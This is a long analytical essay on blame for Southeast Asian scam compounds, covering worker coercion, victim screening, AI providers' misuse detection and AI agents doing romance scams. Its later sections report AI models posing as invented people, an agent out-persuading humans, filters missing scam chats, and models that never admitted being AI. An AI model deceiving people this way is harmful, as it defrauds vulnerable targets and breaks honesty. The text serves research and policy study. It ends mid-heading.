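The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed her theory for harms that many people produce together while mostly following accepted rules. One example in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006) is clothes made in sweatshops. Shoppers, retailers and factory owners together sustain a system in which workers suffer badly. Where particular people's wrongful acts caused a harm, Young holds them responsible under what she calls the liability model. Her "social connection model" adds that everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust system shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. This responsibility concerns the future and implies no guilt. How much a person should do depends on their power over the system, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to act with others.

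Under Young's model, the criminal courts would deal with the leaders of scam compounds, and everybody else would consider what they could change. Platforms and AI model providers would have much to do, because they have power over the tools and earn money from the trade in them. Young also counted people's interest in change, and thought that sweatshop workers share the responsibility because they have the most to gain. By the same reasoning, so would former operators and people who have lost their savings. She did not mean that victims had brought the harm on themselves. Some survivors warn others or help investigators, and seeing this as a contribution to a common task respects them. People still locked in a compound have the strongest interest in change but almost no power to bring it about.

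Martha Nussbaum, another American philosopher, raised an objection in her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), which was published after Young's death. Nussbaum argued that if people have a duty to act and fail to do so, they become blameworthy for that failure. A theory that only looks forward would excuse their past failures. She is right, and her point matters in practice here. A carrier may be innocent when it first learns that a compound uses its network, but if it has done nothing a year later, it is to blame for failing to act.

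Critics also find the idea of connection too loose. Almost everyone has some connection to the scam industry, including the makers of the workers' phones, and Young's criteria do not determine which of them should do what. Thompson similarly warns about shared blame that if everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything. It is also unclear why connection should matter at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes an unresolved dispute about whether the duty to remedy a harm falls on those who caused it or on those most capable of preventing it. If it falls on the most capable, a company's history with the syndicate is irrelevant.

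The philosopher Dale Jamieson takes roughly that position in *Responsibility and climate change*. He proposes "intervention-responsibility", which falls on international organisations, states, firms and individuals according to what each can do. He thinks public debate has greatly neglected the moral responsibility of firms. On his view, a supplier that has done nothing wrong can still have a duty to step in. Thailand could cut the electricity to KK Park without anyone showing that its power companies were accomplices to fraud.

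Capability cannot be the only consideration, or the most competent company would have to solve every problem within its reach. Cutting the power also affects any ordinary households on the same line, so a duty to intervene has to take them into account. A party's connection to the harm can help settle which of several capable parties should act first. A model provider that earns fees from a vendor's traffic has less reason to complain about the cost of checking that vendor than a rival that has never dealt with it.

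Thompson's own solution, prospective design responsibility, addresses much of what the critics find missing in Young. Investigators examine a disaster to find both individual mistakes and defects in the organisation, and then named people become responsible for watching for those defects and correcting them. If the disaster happens again, everyone will know whom to blame, even if many others contributed to it. Thompson admits the irony of solving the problem of many hands by involving more people.

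He criticises the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for refusing to assign individual blame. Its report attributed the disaster partly to a "failure of imagination", so reformers could not tell from that finding whose job to change. An inquiry into a scam chain could make the same mistake by concluding that the technology sector should have been more vigilant. To be useful, the inquiry would have to establish who approved the reseller's account, who at the platform set the limit on messages to strangers, and what each of them could see at the time.

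Thompson wants these overseers to be both independent and well informed, and he recognises that the two requirements conflict. A provider's own employees understand its misuse records best, but they depend on it for their salaries. An outsider has no such reason to be lenient, but may not know which records to ask for.

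## How free the operators are

How much blame the operators deserve depends on how free they were to refuse or leave. If nearly all of them are prisoners, prosecuting every returning worker for fraud would mostly punish victims. If many came for the money and could have gone home, a general rule against punishing operators would protect many ordinary fraudsters. Nobody has surveyed a representative sample of the workforce. The evidence is mainly interviews with people who got out and the impressions of officials and aid workers who dealt with them.

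### Who works in the compounds

Some workers were tricked and then confined. In NPR's *Freed from Cambodia's scam compounds, trafficking victims face a new crisis* (2026), a 24-year-old Ugandan named Shuiab says a recruiter promised him a delivery driver job paying $850 a month. He ended up in a compound behind a casino, where his captors made him scam Americans.

Others knew that the job was fraud but not that they would lose their freedom. *Gender, technology and trafficking in persons* (Lawler, Lyneham and Dowling 2026), a study for the Australian Institute of Criminology, quotes a journalist on recruits who sign a contract to run scams, unaware that managers will lock them up for months and take their passports. Some people stay for the pay. An official told the researchers that a young person earning $50 a month may hear of a job paying $2,000 with food and a bed included, and that the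 number of willing recruits was definitely increasing. A few experienced scammers advertise their services online.

An operator's situation can change over time. Eva, a Ugandan woman whom Lawler and colleagues interviewed, went to Laos to sell beauty products and found that the work was scamming. She refused, and her managers sold her to another compound. When she refused again, they had two men rape her. In a third compound she began to work, because she saw earning money as her only way home. To anyone who met her there, she would have looked like a paid worker seeking "clients".

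The studies don't show how many workers fit each description. OHCHR interviewed 19 survivors from ten countries remotely in 2025, along with 14 officials, academics and aid workers, and drew on written accounts from several dozen more survivors. It chose the 19 because they were victims, so their accounts can't be used to estimate what share of the workforce they represent. OHCHR concluded that most workers were deceived, but that includes people deceived only about the conditions, including the recruits who knew they would be running scams.

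Researchers for Amnesty International's *Falling Through the Cracks* (2026) interviewed 73 people who had recently got out of Cambodian compounds and, NPR reports, judged all of them trafficking victims. If those 73 were a random sample of the whole workforce, the share of workers who had not been trafficked would probably be no more than about 4 per cent. Few people in the field believe it is that low. Cambodia's anti-trafficking committee, as mentioned earlier, rejects over 90 per cent of forced-scamming claims. The gap is too wide to be chance, so Amnesty and the committee must be using different standards or looking at different people. An earlier Amnesty report, *I Was Someone Else's Property* (2025), described scamming compounds as places whose workers suffer confinement or other abuses, which leaves out any scam office whose staff can go home at night.

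Global China Pulse's *Lost in Salvation* draws on 78 interviews with survivors between 2022 and 2024, but analyses only the 20 survivors whom officials had formally recognised as victims. Sixteen of them were Chinese and 18 were men. All 20 said that misleading job advertisements had lured them and that they could not leave, which is unsurprising because officials had already judged them to be victims of trafficking.

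Lawler and colleagues have the best evidence on willing workers, because they consulted 86 police officers, officials, aid workers, journalists and academics. But most of that evidence is second-hand, and they warn that their sources' jobs may bias what they say. They interviewed only three survivors, none from Southeast Asia, and mainly studied women, whom recruiters seem to deceive more consistently than they deceive men.

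Samples drawn from rescue groups lean towards the coerced because a worker who is happy with his commission does not call a rescue group, and he has good reason to keep quiet when he leaves. People who do ask for help also know that a shelter bed, a flight home or immunity from prosecution may depend on their having been forced. But researchers can't interview people who died in a compound or are still locked inside one, which leads them to undercount the coerced. Police samples start from suspects and probably lean towards the willing. The evidence shows that very large numbers of workers were deceived and held, and that many who came knowingly could not leave, but it does not support a percentage for either group.

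### Means of control

Duress law mainly covers imminent threats of serious violence, but much of what keeps workers in a compound is neither violent nor sudden.

Managers usually start by putting the worker in debt for the price they paid the trafficker, then add food and lodging. George, a Ugandan in *Lost in Salvation*, learned on arrival that he owed $2,500 and that the company owned him. Nimal, a Sri Lankan electrician whom Lawler and colleagues interviewed, had to sign a 12-month contract at 20,000 baht a month, with a resignation fee of 1,000,000 baht, or 50 months' pay. Managers fined him 2,000 baht when he fell asleep or refused to work because he needed rest. No court applying the duress tests would treat a debt as a threat of injury, and Cambodian officials often treat the whole matter as a contract dispute.

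Managers also take passports, as they did from all 20 of the recognised victims. Police generally believe survivors about this but file it as a labour dispute too. Taking a passport matters legally because it makes escape harder, even though it doesn't threaten immediate harm. A foreigner without papers risks arrest as soon as he reaches the street.

Managers punish workers who miss their quotas. Wilson, another man who spoke to NPR, said his captors gave him electric shocks for missing his quota. Because the punishment comes after managers have counted the results, a strict court may decide, as in the simplified case, that the worker had time to do something else.

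Violence in the workroom is the clearest immediate threat. One aid worker told Lawler and colleagues about a 19-year-old woman whose boss gave her an electric shock because she was sleepy at her desk. Managers also beat or strip people in front of their colleagues, and a court should accept that as a threat to everyone watching, even if it is unspoken. Survivors also describe managers making them climb stairs over and over or hold heavy objects in the sun, or shutting them away without food or sleep. These punishments leave no scars, and a court might not regard the milder ones as serious injury.

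Operators who perform badly face the threat of being sold. OHCHR reports that syndicates trade workers between compounds, sometimes through online marketplaces, and even between operations in the same building. Women may end up in a brothel and men on a fishing boat. Threatening to sell a woman to a brothel amounts to threatening her with rape, which a court could well treat as serious enough for duress. But a sale takes time to arrange, so the defence might still fail because the threatened harm was not immediate.

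The screen-capture software described earlier lets managers find out quickly when a worker disobeys. Many workers have only a company phone, and a supervisor watches when they contact their families. One survivor saw managers beat a man severely for trying to contact the police. Another reported his own case under his real name, through a blogger who exposes scam companies. The next day his manager demanded to know how he dared to think of leaving, and guards stripped him, beat him with wires and left him in a dark room for three days. Workers who have seen such punishment have good reason to expect that refusing or calling for help will soon bring violence.

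Monitoring also affects whether a worker had a reasonable way to escape. Franceschini and Li describe a young Chinese man, Jack, who jumped from a third-floor window while the guard slept, broke both ankles and crawled 100 metres to a waiting car. The compound's manager offered $20,000 for his capture. Survivors say compounds in Myanmar pay villagers to bring escapees back.

### How officials decide who is a victim

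In Cambodia, a survivor who wants recognition must either get out with police help or report to the police afterwards. Local officers interview him and, if they accept that he may be a trafficking victim, send him to Phnom Penh, where several agencies question him over one or two months. If they recognise him as a victim, he goes to a shelter. After his embassy issues travel documents, he may wait another three to seven months for the immigration authority to clear him to leave. If the agencies reject his claim, he goes to immigration detention and may face charges. Among the survivors interviewed for *Lost in Salvation*, none who left a Cambodian compound without police help persuaded officers to treat their cases as trafficking. This is a serious flaw because two of the three usual ways out, paying a ransom and escaping, don't involve the police.

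The agencies judge cases against lists of indicators that they keep secret so that impostors cannot rehearse the right answers. The secrecy also prevents rejected workers from finding out what they failed to prove. The International Labour Organization publishes a list of 11 signs of forced labour, and *Lost in Salvation* rates how hard each would be for a scam worker to prove. Six are hard, including threats, debt bondage and excessive overtime. Only three are easy, including confiscated documents, though police tend to treat confiscation as a labour matter.

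Officers often begin with how the person crossed the border. Dew was one of 94 Thais whom Thai police brought back from Cambodia. According to Coconuts' *Traffickers escape justice over borders as victims go punished at home*, she had seen captors torture other Thais, but officers handcuffed her on arrival. A ministry then told her that she did not look like a victim, because she had willingly ridden a pickup truck over the border without paying. The free ride could just as well support her story, since traffickers commonly pay for the journey and add the cost to the worker's debt. A Thai migration officer quoted in *Lost in Salvation* reasoned the same way: "But you went and you agreed." That reasoning leaves out the Palermo Protocol's rule on consent.

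A phone can also count against a worker. In 2024 China's highest court, its top prosecutors and its police ministry instructed courts that a suspect who kept free contact with the outside world was generally not coerced. That makes sense if the contact really was free, but some workers had to phone their families under supervision and say that all was well, and their call records would look like evidence of freedom. Wages can mislead too, since several survivors said managers made them send their small pay home as proof that they were safe. British prosecutors made a similar mistake about V.C.L.'s phone and cash.

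Police may also refuse to treat people as victims just because they were seen outdoors. In August 2023 the Indonesian embassy in Phnom Penh announced that it was bringing home 41 victims of scam operations. Cambodian police replied that the 41 were not victims, because witnesses had seen some of them walking outside the building.

Even if a claim succeeds in one country, another may not accept it. Chinese criminal law recognises only women and children as trafficking victims. One Chinese man, who escaped by jumping out of a car in Thailand, had a document from Chinese police confirming that he had been illegally detained. Thai police told him he still had to go through their process, which would take months. Some officials refuse to help at all. In a 2023 complaint to ASEAN's human rights body, the Global Alliance Against Traffic in Women cited a man who said the Chinese embassy in Cambodia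 had told him, "Adults have to pay for their decisions".

Poor interviewing adds to the errors. The US State Department's *2024 Trafficking in Persons Report* criticised Thai officials for inconsistent and ineffective interviews that left many victims unidentified. *Responses to Trafficking in Persons for Forced Criminality in the Thai Context* (Li, 2024) found that the authorities also excluded aid groups from screening, although these groups often know the compounds best.

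Of the 78 survivors, 20 were recognised as victims. Many of the other 58, probably most of them, chose to pay a fine and go home rather than wait for months, and nobody knows how many willing scammers pass the test by telling a convincing story, so these figures don't give an error rate. *Lost in Salvation* proposes that officials stop demanding direct proof of force and consider how deeply the person was involved, whether they sought help or tried to escape, and whether they cooperate with police. Considering whether they sought help risks missing the people who were intimidated most effectively, since someone who has watched a colleague being beaten for calling the police may never try it.

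### Coercion and the sense of agency

Some psychologists have tested whether people who act under orders feel less agency over their actions. *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment with 60 female students, each paired with a stranger. One student in each pair pressed a key, and a tone followed after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds. In one group, a certain key took 5 pence from the other student and gave it to the presser. In another group, it gave the other student a painful electric shock and earned the presser 5 pence. The students then swapped roles.

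Each student first chose freely for 60 rounds whether to do the harm. For another 60 rounds, an experimenter stood beside her and told her each time what to do. After every press, she estimated the delay before the tone. People usually judge this delay to be shorter when they act intentionally than when somebody else moves their hand. Psychologists therefore use it as an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. People cannot easily use this measure to make themselves look innocent.

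The students' estimates averaged 370 milliseconds when they chose freely and 437 when they followed orders. The longer figure was close to their estimates when the experimenter pressed their finger down for them. It made no difference whether the order was to do harm or to refrain. In a second experiment with 20 students, the brain's response to the tone was weaker under orders. These students rated their responsibility at 87 per cent when they chose freely and 35 per cent when they obeyed.

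Later results are mixed. *Obedience induces agentic shifts* (Akyüz, Marien and colleagues, 2024) repeated the money version online with recorded orders and a fictitious victim. It also varied whether people chose freely first or obeyed first, which Caspar and colleagues had not done. The time estimates still differed, at 348 and 370 milliseconds, but the gap was about a third as large as in the earlier study. The researchers did not check whether participants believed the victim was real. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (Caspar, Beyer and colleagues, 2021) used a similar task in a brain scanner and found no average difference in the time estimates of the 25 people scanned. Their ratings of their own responsibility still fell by more than half under orders.

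These experiments tested obedience more than the kind of coercion found in a compound, because nobody faced a threat for refusing. The time measure is also disputed. Papers such as *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* (2024) cite research suggesting that the measure reflects a belief that one event caused another, whether or not anybody intended it. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025), a study of civilians and officer cadets, time estimates indicated a weaker sense of agency when people disobeyed an order than when they obeyed it, although refusing looks like the freer act.

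Even a perfect measure of how much control people feel would not settle blame. In *Only giving orders?*, a 2018 follow-up by Caspar's group, people who gave orders also showed a reduced sense of agency. If feeling less in control were an excuse, it would excuse the compound's managers along with the workers. Judging by that feeling would also wrongly deny an excuse to a worker who plans a three-week romance with full concentration and feels in control of every message, but whose managers will beat him if he stops. He has an excuse because of what would happen if he refused. Caspar and colleagues deny that their finding excuses people who say they were only obeying orders, since society can still expect people to resist.

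The research does support the narrower claim that former operators who say the scams did not feel like their own doing may be reporting what they felt at the time rather than inventing an excuse afterwards.

### Evidence that would narrow the dispute

The best way to learn the mix of willing and coerced operators would be to interview a random sample of everyone who leaves a group of compounds at once, before officials sort them. One chance to do this came in February 2025, when about 7,000 people left compounds along the Thai-Myanmar border in just over two weeks, according to OHCHR. Interviewers would have to promise that no answer could be used in court or affect a claim for help, so that neither group gained anything by lying.

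Investigators could test those answers against records from inside the compounds. Chat logs show whether a worker warned targets or let them go, and whether he kept pressing them after he had met his quota. For example, if managers beat anyone who brings in fewer than two new targets a day and most workers stop at two, fear probably explains their effort. If many go on to five or six and collect commission, money probably explains part of theirs. Investigators would also need quota records, because quotas may rise with success.

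Ledgers of fines, wages and sales of workers would be even more useful than chat logs or the monitoring software's records, because they show how the syndicate treated a worker as well as the work he did. A worker whom the syndicate bought for $5,000 and fined every week is hard to mistake for an ordinary employee. Gate records could show who went out alone and came back.

All these records have a weakness because managers made them for their own purposes. A high score may belong to an enthusiastic worker or a very frightened one, and a blank in the punishment book does not prove that nobody was hurt. Investigators could reduce the problem by following the same person over time. If his results rose sharply the day after a beating, or fell after he asked to leave, the log would support his account much better than a yearly total would.

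Governments could also publish the evidence they already hold on how many people they screen, how many they recognise, the reasons for each rejection and how often a second review reverses the decision. Dew asked another agency for such a review. If these reviews often reverse the first decision, the first screening is unreliable, and a court should give little weight to the fact that a worker failed it.

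## What AI suppliers can know about misuse

AI companies also have records of scams that their products helped with. A supplier's blame depends largely on what it knew or had reason to know, so it matters what someone could learn from those records.

### How a request reaches the model provider

Suppose the man in the simplified case wants to tell the woman that he hopes her mother is feeling better. He types this into the vendor's program in his own language. The program adds an instruction to translate the message and sends both to the model provider, along with a key. The key is a secret code that identifies the paying customer. The model translates the message, the program displays the translation, and the man sends it to the woman.

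The key belongs to the vendor, so the provider sees one business customer with many translation requests and can't tell which came from this man, from a worker in another compound or from an honest exporter. Di Girolamo found that SCRM Champion used OpenAI's models both directly and through Dify, a platform on which developers build products that can switch between models. Through Dify, a provider may handle only one step of a conversation. The record is fuller when a worker logs in to a chatbot himself, because his requests build up in one account, where an investigator can read them in order.

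| Party | What it can normally see | What it normally can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider, direct use | Everything typed into the account, and roughly where it came from | Where the text goes next, and any payment |
| Model provider, through a vendor | The text of each request, the total traffic and the vendor's account details | Which worker or syndicate sent a request |
| Tool vendor | Its customers, the features they use and perhaps their chats | What happens in the workroom |
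| Encrypted messaging platform | The age of each account, how many strangers it writes to and users' complaints | The messages and the software that wrote them |
| Carrier | The amount of traffic and the addresses it moves between | The content |
| Bank | The payment and the receiving account | The weeks of conversation before it |

Outside the syndicate, only the target normally sees both the conversation and the payment, and she doesn't know who is writing to her.

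### Why a single message looks harmless

A message hoping that somebody's mother feels better becomes part of a fraud if the sender is lying about who he is and plans to ask for money. Neither fact is in the text, so the message alone isn't evidence of fraud.

Sometimes a supplier needs to know market prices to recognise a deceptive job offer. In June 2025 OpenAI described ChatGPT users, probably in Cambodia, who wrote job offers that included paying more than $5 for a single "like" on TikTok. This looks like easy work unless the reader knows that some sellers charge less than $10 for 1,000 likes. OpenAI recognised the scheme by combining its own records with information from elsewhere.

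The information an AI supplier lacks can also be on another company's service. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a group, probably also in Cambodia, that invited Americans to join WhatsApp groups about investing. Anyone who joined saw what looked like a chat among half a dozen strangers, one of them an expert and the others investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had used ChatGPT to translate the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block. OpenAI could compare the translation with the WhatsApp chat because the scammers had happened to text one of its investigators.

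Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found the same problem on a much larger scale. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio with more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 invented people to at least 25,000 real users. The studio also used some real people, but they were gig workers, and it was not a scam compound. Its instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-play app. Still, in a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some where users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude's written reasoning mentioned the harm, though Claude stayed in character. Anthropic's conclusion that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange" is therefore slightly too strong. A provider could search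 a model's reasoning for such remarks and treat them as warnings.

Providers learn more from an account's overall behaviour, such as how many conversations it carries on at once and whether they all follow the same stages. Di Girolamo recommends that makers of translation software track the volume and origin of requests. But honest businesses can produce similar patterns, and they vastly outnumber scammers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider has 100 million accounts and syndicates use 1,000 of them. A check that catches 90 per cent of the syndicates' accounts and wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000 would flag 900 scam accounts and about 100,000 honest ones. Closing every flagged account would shut more than 100 honest accounts for each scam account.

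If the provider then applied a second check of the same accuracy, based on unrelated evidence, 810 scam accounts and about 100 honest ones would still be flagged. Real checks overlap, so the improvement would be smaller. For example, both checks might flag an honest Chinese exporter with staff in Myanmar.

To combine signs in this way, the provider must keep records for a while, but some business customers use services that keep none. Anthropic concluded that detecting misuse in biological research requires information about the account and its institution, as well as some retained data. The same is probably true of scams, since they can last for weeks.

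### What providers have found

The most revealing records come from people who used ChatGPT for office work. OpenAI banned a scam centre, very probably in Myanmar, that used ChatGPT to write fraudulent material and also to draw up schedules, manage accounts, and assign desks and dormitory places. Some operators asked about the criminal penalties for running online scams.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Cambodian operation that sold a fake dating service to Indonesian men. Its staff used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. They also used it for daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to take at the end. A few users said they worked in scams, and someone asking for tax advice gave "scammer" as their occupation.

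Anyone who read those reports would know what the accounts were for. But such cases probably make detection look easier than it is, because the syndicates left obvious evidence. All but one of the accounts OpenAI banned in the Indonesian case were ordinary ChatGPT accounts, and the other belonged to an API customer. A syndicate that works through a vendor's program may never give the provider anything as clear as a desk plan. OpenAI's estimates of the harm also rely on what the scammers typed, and OpenAI has said of another scam that it cannot verify what happens outside its own tools.

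No provider sees the whole of an operation, even when the users are careless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the groups it bans increasingly use several companies' models. The dating-app studio also used several, and Anthropic passed its findings to the other companies. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) concentrates on hacking and influence campaigns, although KT includes a Gemini chatbot. Most of the published detail about scam centres therefore comes from OpenAI, which may only mean that OpenAI publishes more.

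OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, and in October 2025 it put this at up to three times more often than people use it for scams. Some targets probably kept their savings because of this. But if both figures are right, people use ChatGPT for scams at least hundreds of thousands of times a month. The true number may be higher, because OpenAI can only count the scams it recognises, and a scammer's request to translate a friendly message looks like anyone else's. The two uses are also hard to compare, since someone who checks a suspicious text protects one person, while a scam operator may be writing to a hundred.

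OpenAI therefore knows that scammers use its product, and roughly how often. American courts have mostly refused to treat this kind of general knowledge as complicity. But it is enough to create the duty Thompson describes, which is to take reasonable precautions against misuse that a company knows is likely.

### What outsiders can tell a provider

Companies have found some misuse only after others pointed to it. A lead from WhatsApp exposed one Cambodian operation, and information from the Associated Press led OpenAI to the three accounts it banned. OpenAI had either missed those accounts or not yet acted on them, even though it could see its logs and the reporters could not. The reporters had leaked files, and former scammers had told them which programs the compounds used. A provider cannot easily learn that from translation requests.

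Three accounts are too few to show how much OpenAI misses, but they do show that a provider can add to what it learns from its own monitoring by asking people who have been inside these operations. Rescue groups and former operators could tell it which tools are in use, probably at little cost.

Outside information also makes it harder for suppliers to claim ignorance. The International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking charity, obtained commercially available advertising data that recorded the coordinates and internet addresses of devices inside four compounds in Myanmar. Any large company could look for such data and compare the addresses with those of its own customers. A match would be a reason to look more closely, though not proof of fraud, since many ordinary people in Myanmar share a provider with the compounds. The Associated Press gave each company named in its story detailed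 data on the location and timing of the connections. An internet provider that could previously say it had only a general idea of the problem now has a specific warning, and several companies told the reporters that they had acted on theirs.

Companies can also pool what they know. In May 2026, the US Scam Center Strike Force and companies including Google, Meta and SpaceX spent four days acting against Southeast Asian scam networks. Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026) reports that they disrupted over 1.4 million email and social media accounts. It is unclear from this number how many of the accounts were active, or how many the scammers soon replaced. Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data* reports that OpenAI has also joined other large companies in signing an accord against online fraud, which an interviewee expected to increase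 information sharing.

### Signs of forced labour in the logs

In its July 2026 report on the operation that WhatsApp had pointed to, OpenAI described evidence of trafficking as well as fraud. The users, probably in or near the Cambodian border city of Poipet, made advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals, lodging and visas. They kept records of workers' debts, fines and pay deductions. Some conversations referred to apparent detention, escape attempts, and the criminal liability of people forced by traffickers to run scams. OpenAI said it could not determine any individual's circumstances. It banned the accounts and shared information with other companies and the authorities, but did not mention trying to reach the workers.

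Much of this evidence seems to have come from people running the operation, since workers don't usually keep the records of their own fines. Requests from the workers themselves are harder to interpret. The people in Myanmar who asked about criminal penalties may have been prisoners wondering whether it was safe to escape, or willing scammers worried about arrest.

People disagree about whether a provider that finds evidence of forced labour must alert someone. Providers now decide for themselves, and Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". The argument for a duty is that a provider may be the only party outside the compound that has seen the signs, and reporting them takes little effort, so it should act even if it did nothing wrong.

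The main danger is to the workers. Militias protect compounds in Myanmar, and one survivor's manager confronted him the day after he had reported his own case. If a provider sends a report to the nearest police station, managers may hear of it first and punish whoever used the account. A worker who loses his translator when the account is closed may also miss his quota and be beaten for it. Nobody outside knows how often that happens. The risk is a reason to contact the workers' home governments or a rescue group before closing the account, but not a good reason to leave it open, since the fraud would continue. Rescuers would still need a building and a name, and OpenAI could place this network only in or around a city.

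The other objection is about privacy. Domestic workers write about confiscated passports, people leaving violent partners write about escape, and novelists write about both. If a provider searched everyone's conversations for these subjects and reported what it found, the people who most need confidential advice would have reason to stop asking for it. Some of the people affected would not be the provider's customers. For example, Anthropic found that two Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had passed their users' requests to Claude, apparently without telling those users.

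A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. It would apply only when a provider had already investigated an account for fraud and decided to close it, so its staff would not read anyone else's conversations. The provider would have to send evidence of forced labour to somebody able to use it safely, and keep a copy, because records of debts and fines are among the best evidence that an operator was coerced. A worker facing a fraud charge at home may not know that his manager's ledger is in ChatGPT's logs, and if the provider deletes it, he loses evidence that could clear him. Prosecutors could also use the logs against workers, so a court would need to make sure the defence saw them too.

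### Data that would show what suppliers could have known

Providers mostly publish counts of what they stopped. Anthropic closed 1.45 million accounts for violations of all kinds in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). A higher number next year could result from better detection or more abuse.

An audited detection rate would be much more informative. An independent auditor could start with accounts that police seizures or leaked files had already linked to compounds, then check what share of them the provider had flagged before anyone told it. The three accounts from the Associated Press can't be used this way because the reporters' information may also have pointed to accounts that OpenAI had already closed, and nobody has published how many. The auditor should report separate rates for direct users and for customers who come through vendors or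 resellers, since a good average could hide a very low rate for the second group. The false alarm rate also matters, because a provider could catch every scammer by closing every account.

A low detection rate wouldn't by itself prove that a provider was careless. The auditor would also have to run a better search over the same stored records. If a simple search found most of the accounts the provider had missed, the provider could have known about them and chose not to look. If a thorough search found few more, the provider's ignorance was probably honest. Internal dates and messages would help distinguish a slow process from wilful blindness.

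Support messages would be the best evidence of what the tool vendors knew. If SCRM Champion's translation-checking desk ever operated, police who recovered its records could see whether its staff were correcting love letters like Ella's.

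## What changes when software does the deceiving

In the compounds described so far, a worker chooses or edits each message, even when a model has written it. An AI agent, a program that uses a model to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, could do that work alone. A syndicate could give the agent a false identity and a plan and have it write to the woman in the simplified case for three weeks. The syndicate would then not need to trap the man, and there would be no worker to convict or excuse for sending the messages.

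### How much of the work an agent could take over

*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, including Ivan Franceschini and Ling Li, has the most detailed evidence. The team interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 were more senior people such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

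Junior workers find targets, often by pretending to have texted a wrong number, and win their trust. Senior staff then take over and persuade the targets to pay. In one Myanmar division of about 300 people, 87 per cent of the staff worked on finding targets and building trust. If software did all of this work, the division would need about 40 people. One division is not enough evidence for the claim in the paper's abstract, which presents 87 per cent as a figure for scam labour in general. But 127 of the 145 insiders described similar hand-overs, so the split between junior and senior work is probably common.

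From late 2024 the team also asked about AI. All 34 insiders interviewed in that period said workers used ChatGPT every day. Managers forbade Chinese models because they feared government surveillance. Workers typically pasted in a target's messages and copied out a reply. Some compounds were testing bots that send the first greeting, or tools that let one worker answer several targets at once. None of the insiders described software that ran the whole trust-building stage.

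### A week with two strangers

To find out whether software could do it, the team recruited 36 volunteers, mostly through a university. Four took part only in a pilot and 10 others dropped out, which left 22. The researchers told the volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two strangers on WhatsApp for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One stranger was a person trained for six hours in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI agent. Both followed a seven-day plan based on scam playbooks, though the conversations stayed platonic.

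Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the agent's messages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised each day's chat for the agent to refer back to. Other parts of the program split replies into short bursts, added typing errors and delays, and restarted the conversation after a long silence. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform.

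The agent persuaded 46 per cent of the volunteers to install its app, and the human partner persuaded 18 per cent. Volunteers also trusted the agent more on a combined questionnaire score (p = 0.007, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if they trusted both equally). The difference was clearest for emotional trust, while for reliability it was small enough to be due to chance. One volunteer said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Most volunteers sent the agent far more messages than they sent the human.

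The sample was only 22 people, so 46 and 18 per cent mean about ten volunteers and four. The paper gives no p-value for that difference. The same people dealt with both partners, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many did what both asked. If all four who did what the human asked also did what the agent asked, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.03. If none of them did, the p-value is about 0.18, which is weak evidence. The partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle for the human and a productivity tool for the agent, so some volunteers may have wanted one app more than the other.

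The comparison is weak evidence about real scams. Real scammers have months of practice and fear a beating if they fail, and real targets can ignore a stranger, whereas the volunteers had agreed to keep talking. Installing a free app is also much easier than sending $40,000. The experiment does show that an agent can pass as a friendly human for a week with people who don't expect software, and newer models would probably do it better.

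Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since some volunteers had briefly suspected the agent but accepted its excuses. If so, a warning early in a conversation might help targets act on such doubts.

### What the safeguards missed

The team also tested three content filters that developers use to screen text: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. They used GPT-4.1 to write 250 week-long romance-scam conversations, covering only the friendly stages before anyone asks for money, and had experts check a sample. The filters flagged between 1.6 and 18.8 per cent of the conversations, but never as scams. For example, one filter flagged a message about "rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment.

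Llama Guard caught 97.6 per cent of a comparison set of tax scams, which rely on threats and urgency. The other two filters caught none of the tax scams either, because their makers designed them to find abuse rather than fraud. The test therefore confirms that friendly messages look harmless one at a time. It doesn't measure what a provider's investigators could learn from an account's behaviour over weeks.

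In a second test, the researchers gave the agent's instructions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, then asked each model 100 times, in five wordings, whether it was an AI. None ever admitted it. Few honest businesses need a model that denies being software to someone who sincerely asks, whereas many honest users need translation. The main difficulty in preventing such denials is telling a sincere question from one in a role-play that the user has chosen. Gressel and colleagues reported their findings to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025, so those companies have known about this weakness since then.

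### Whether compounds are cutting staff

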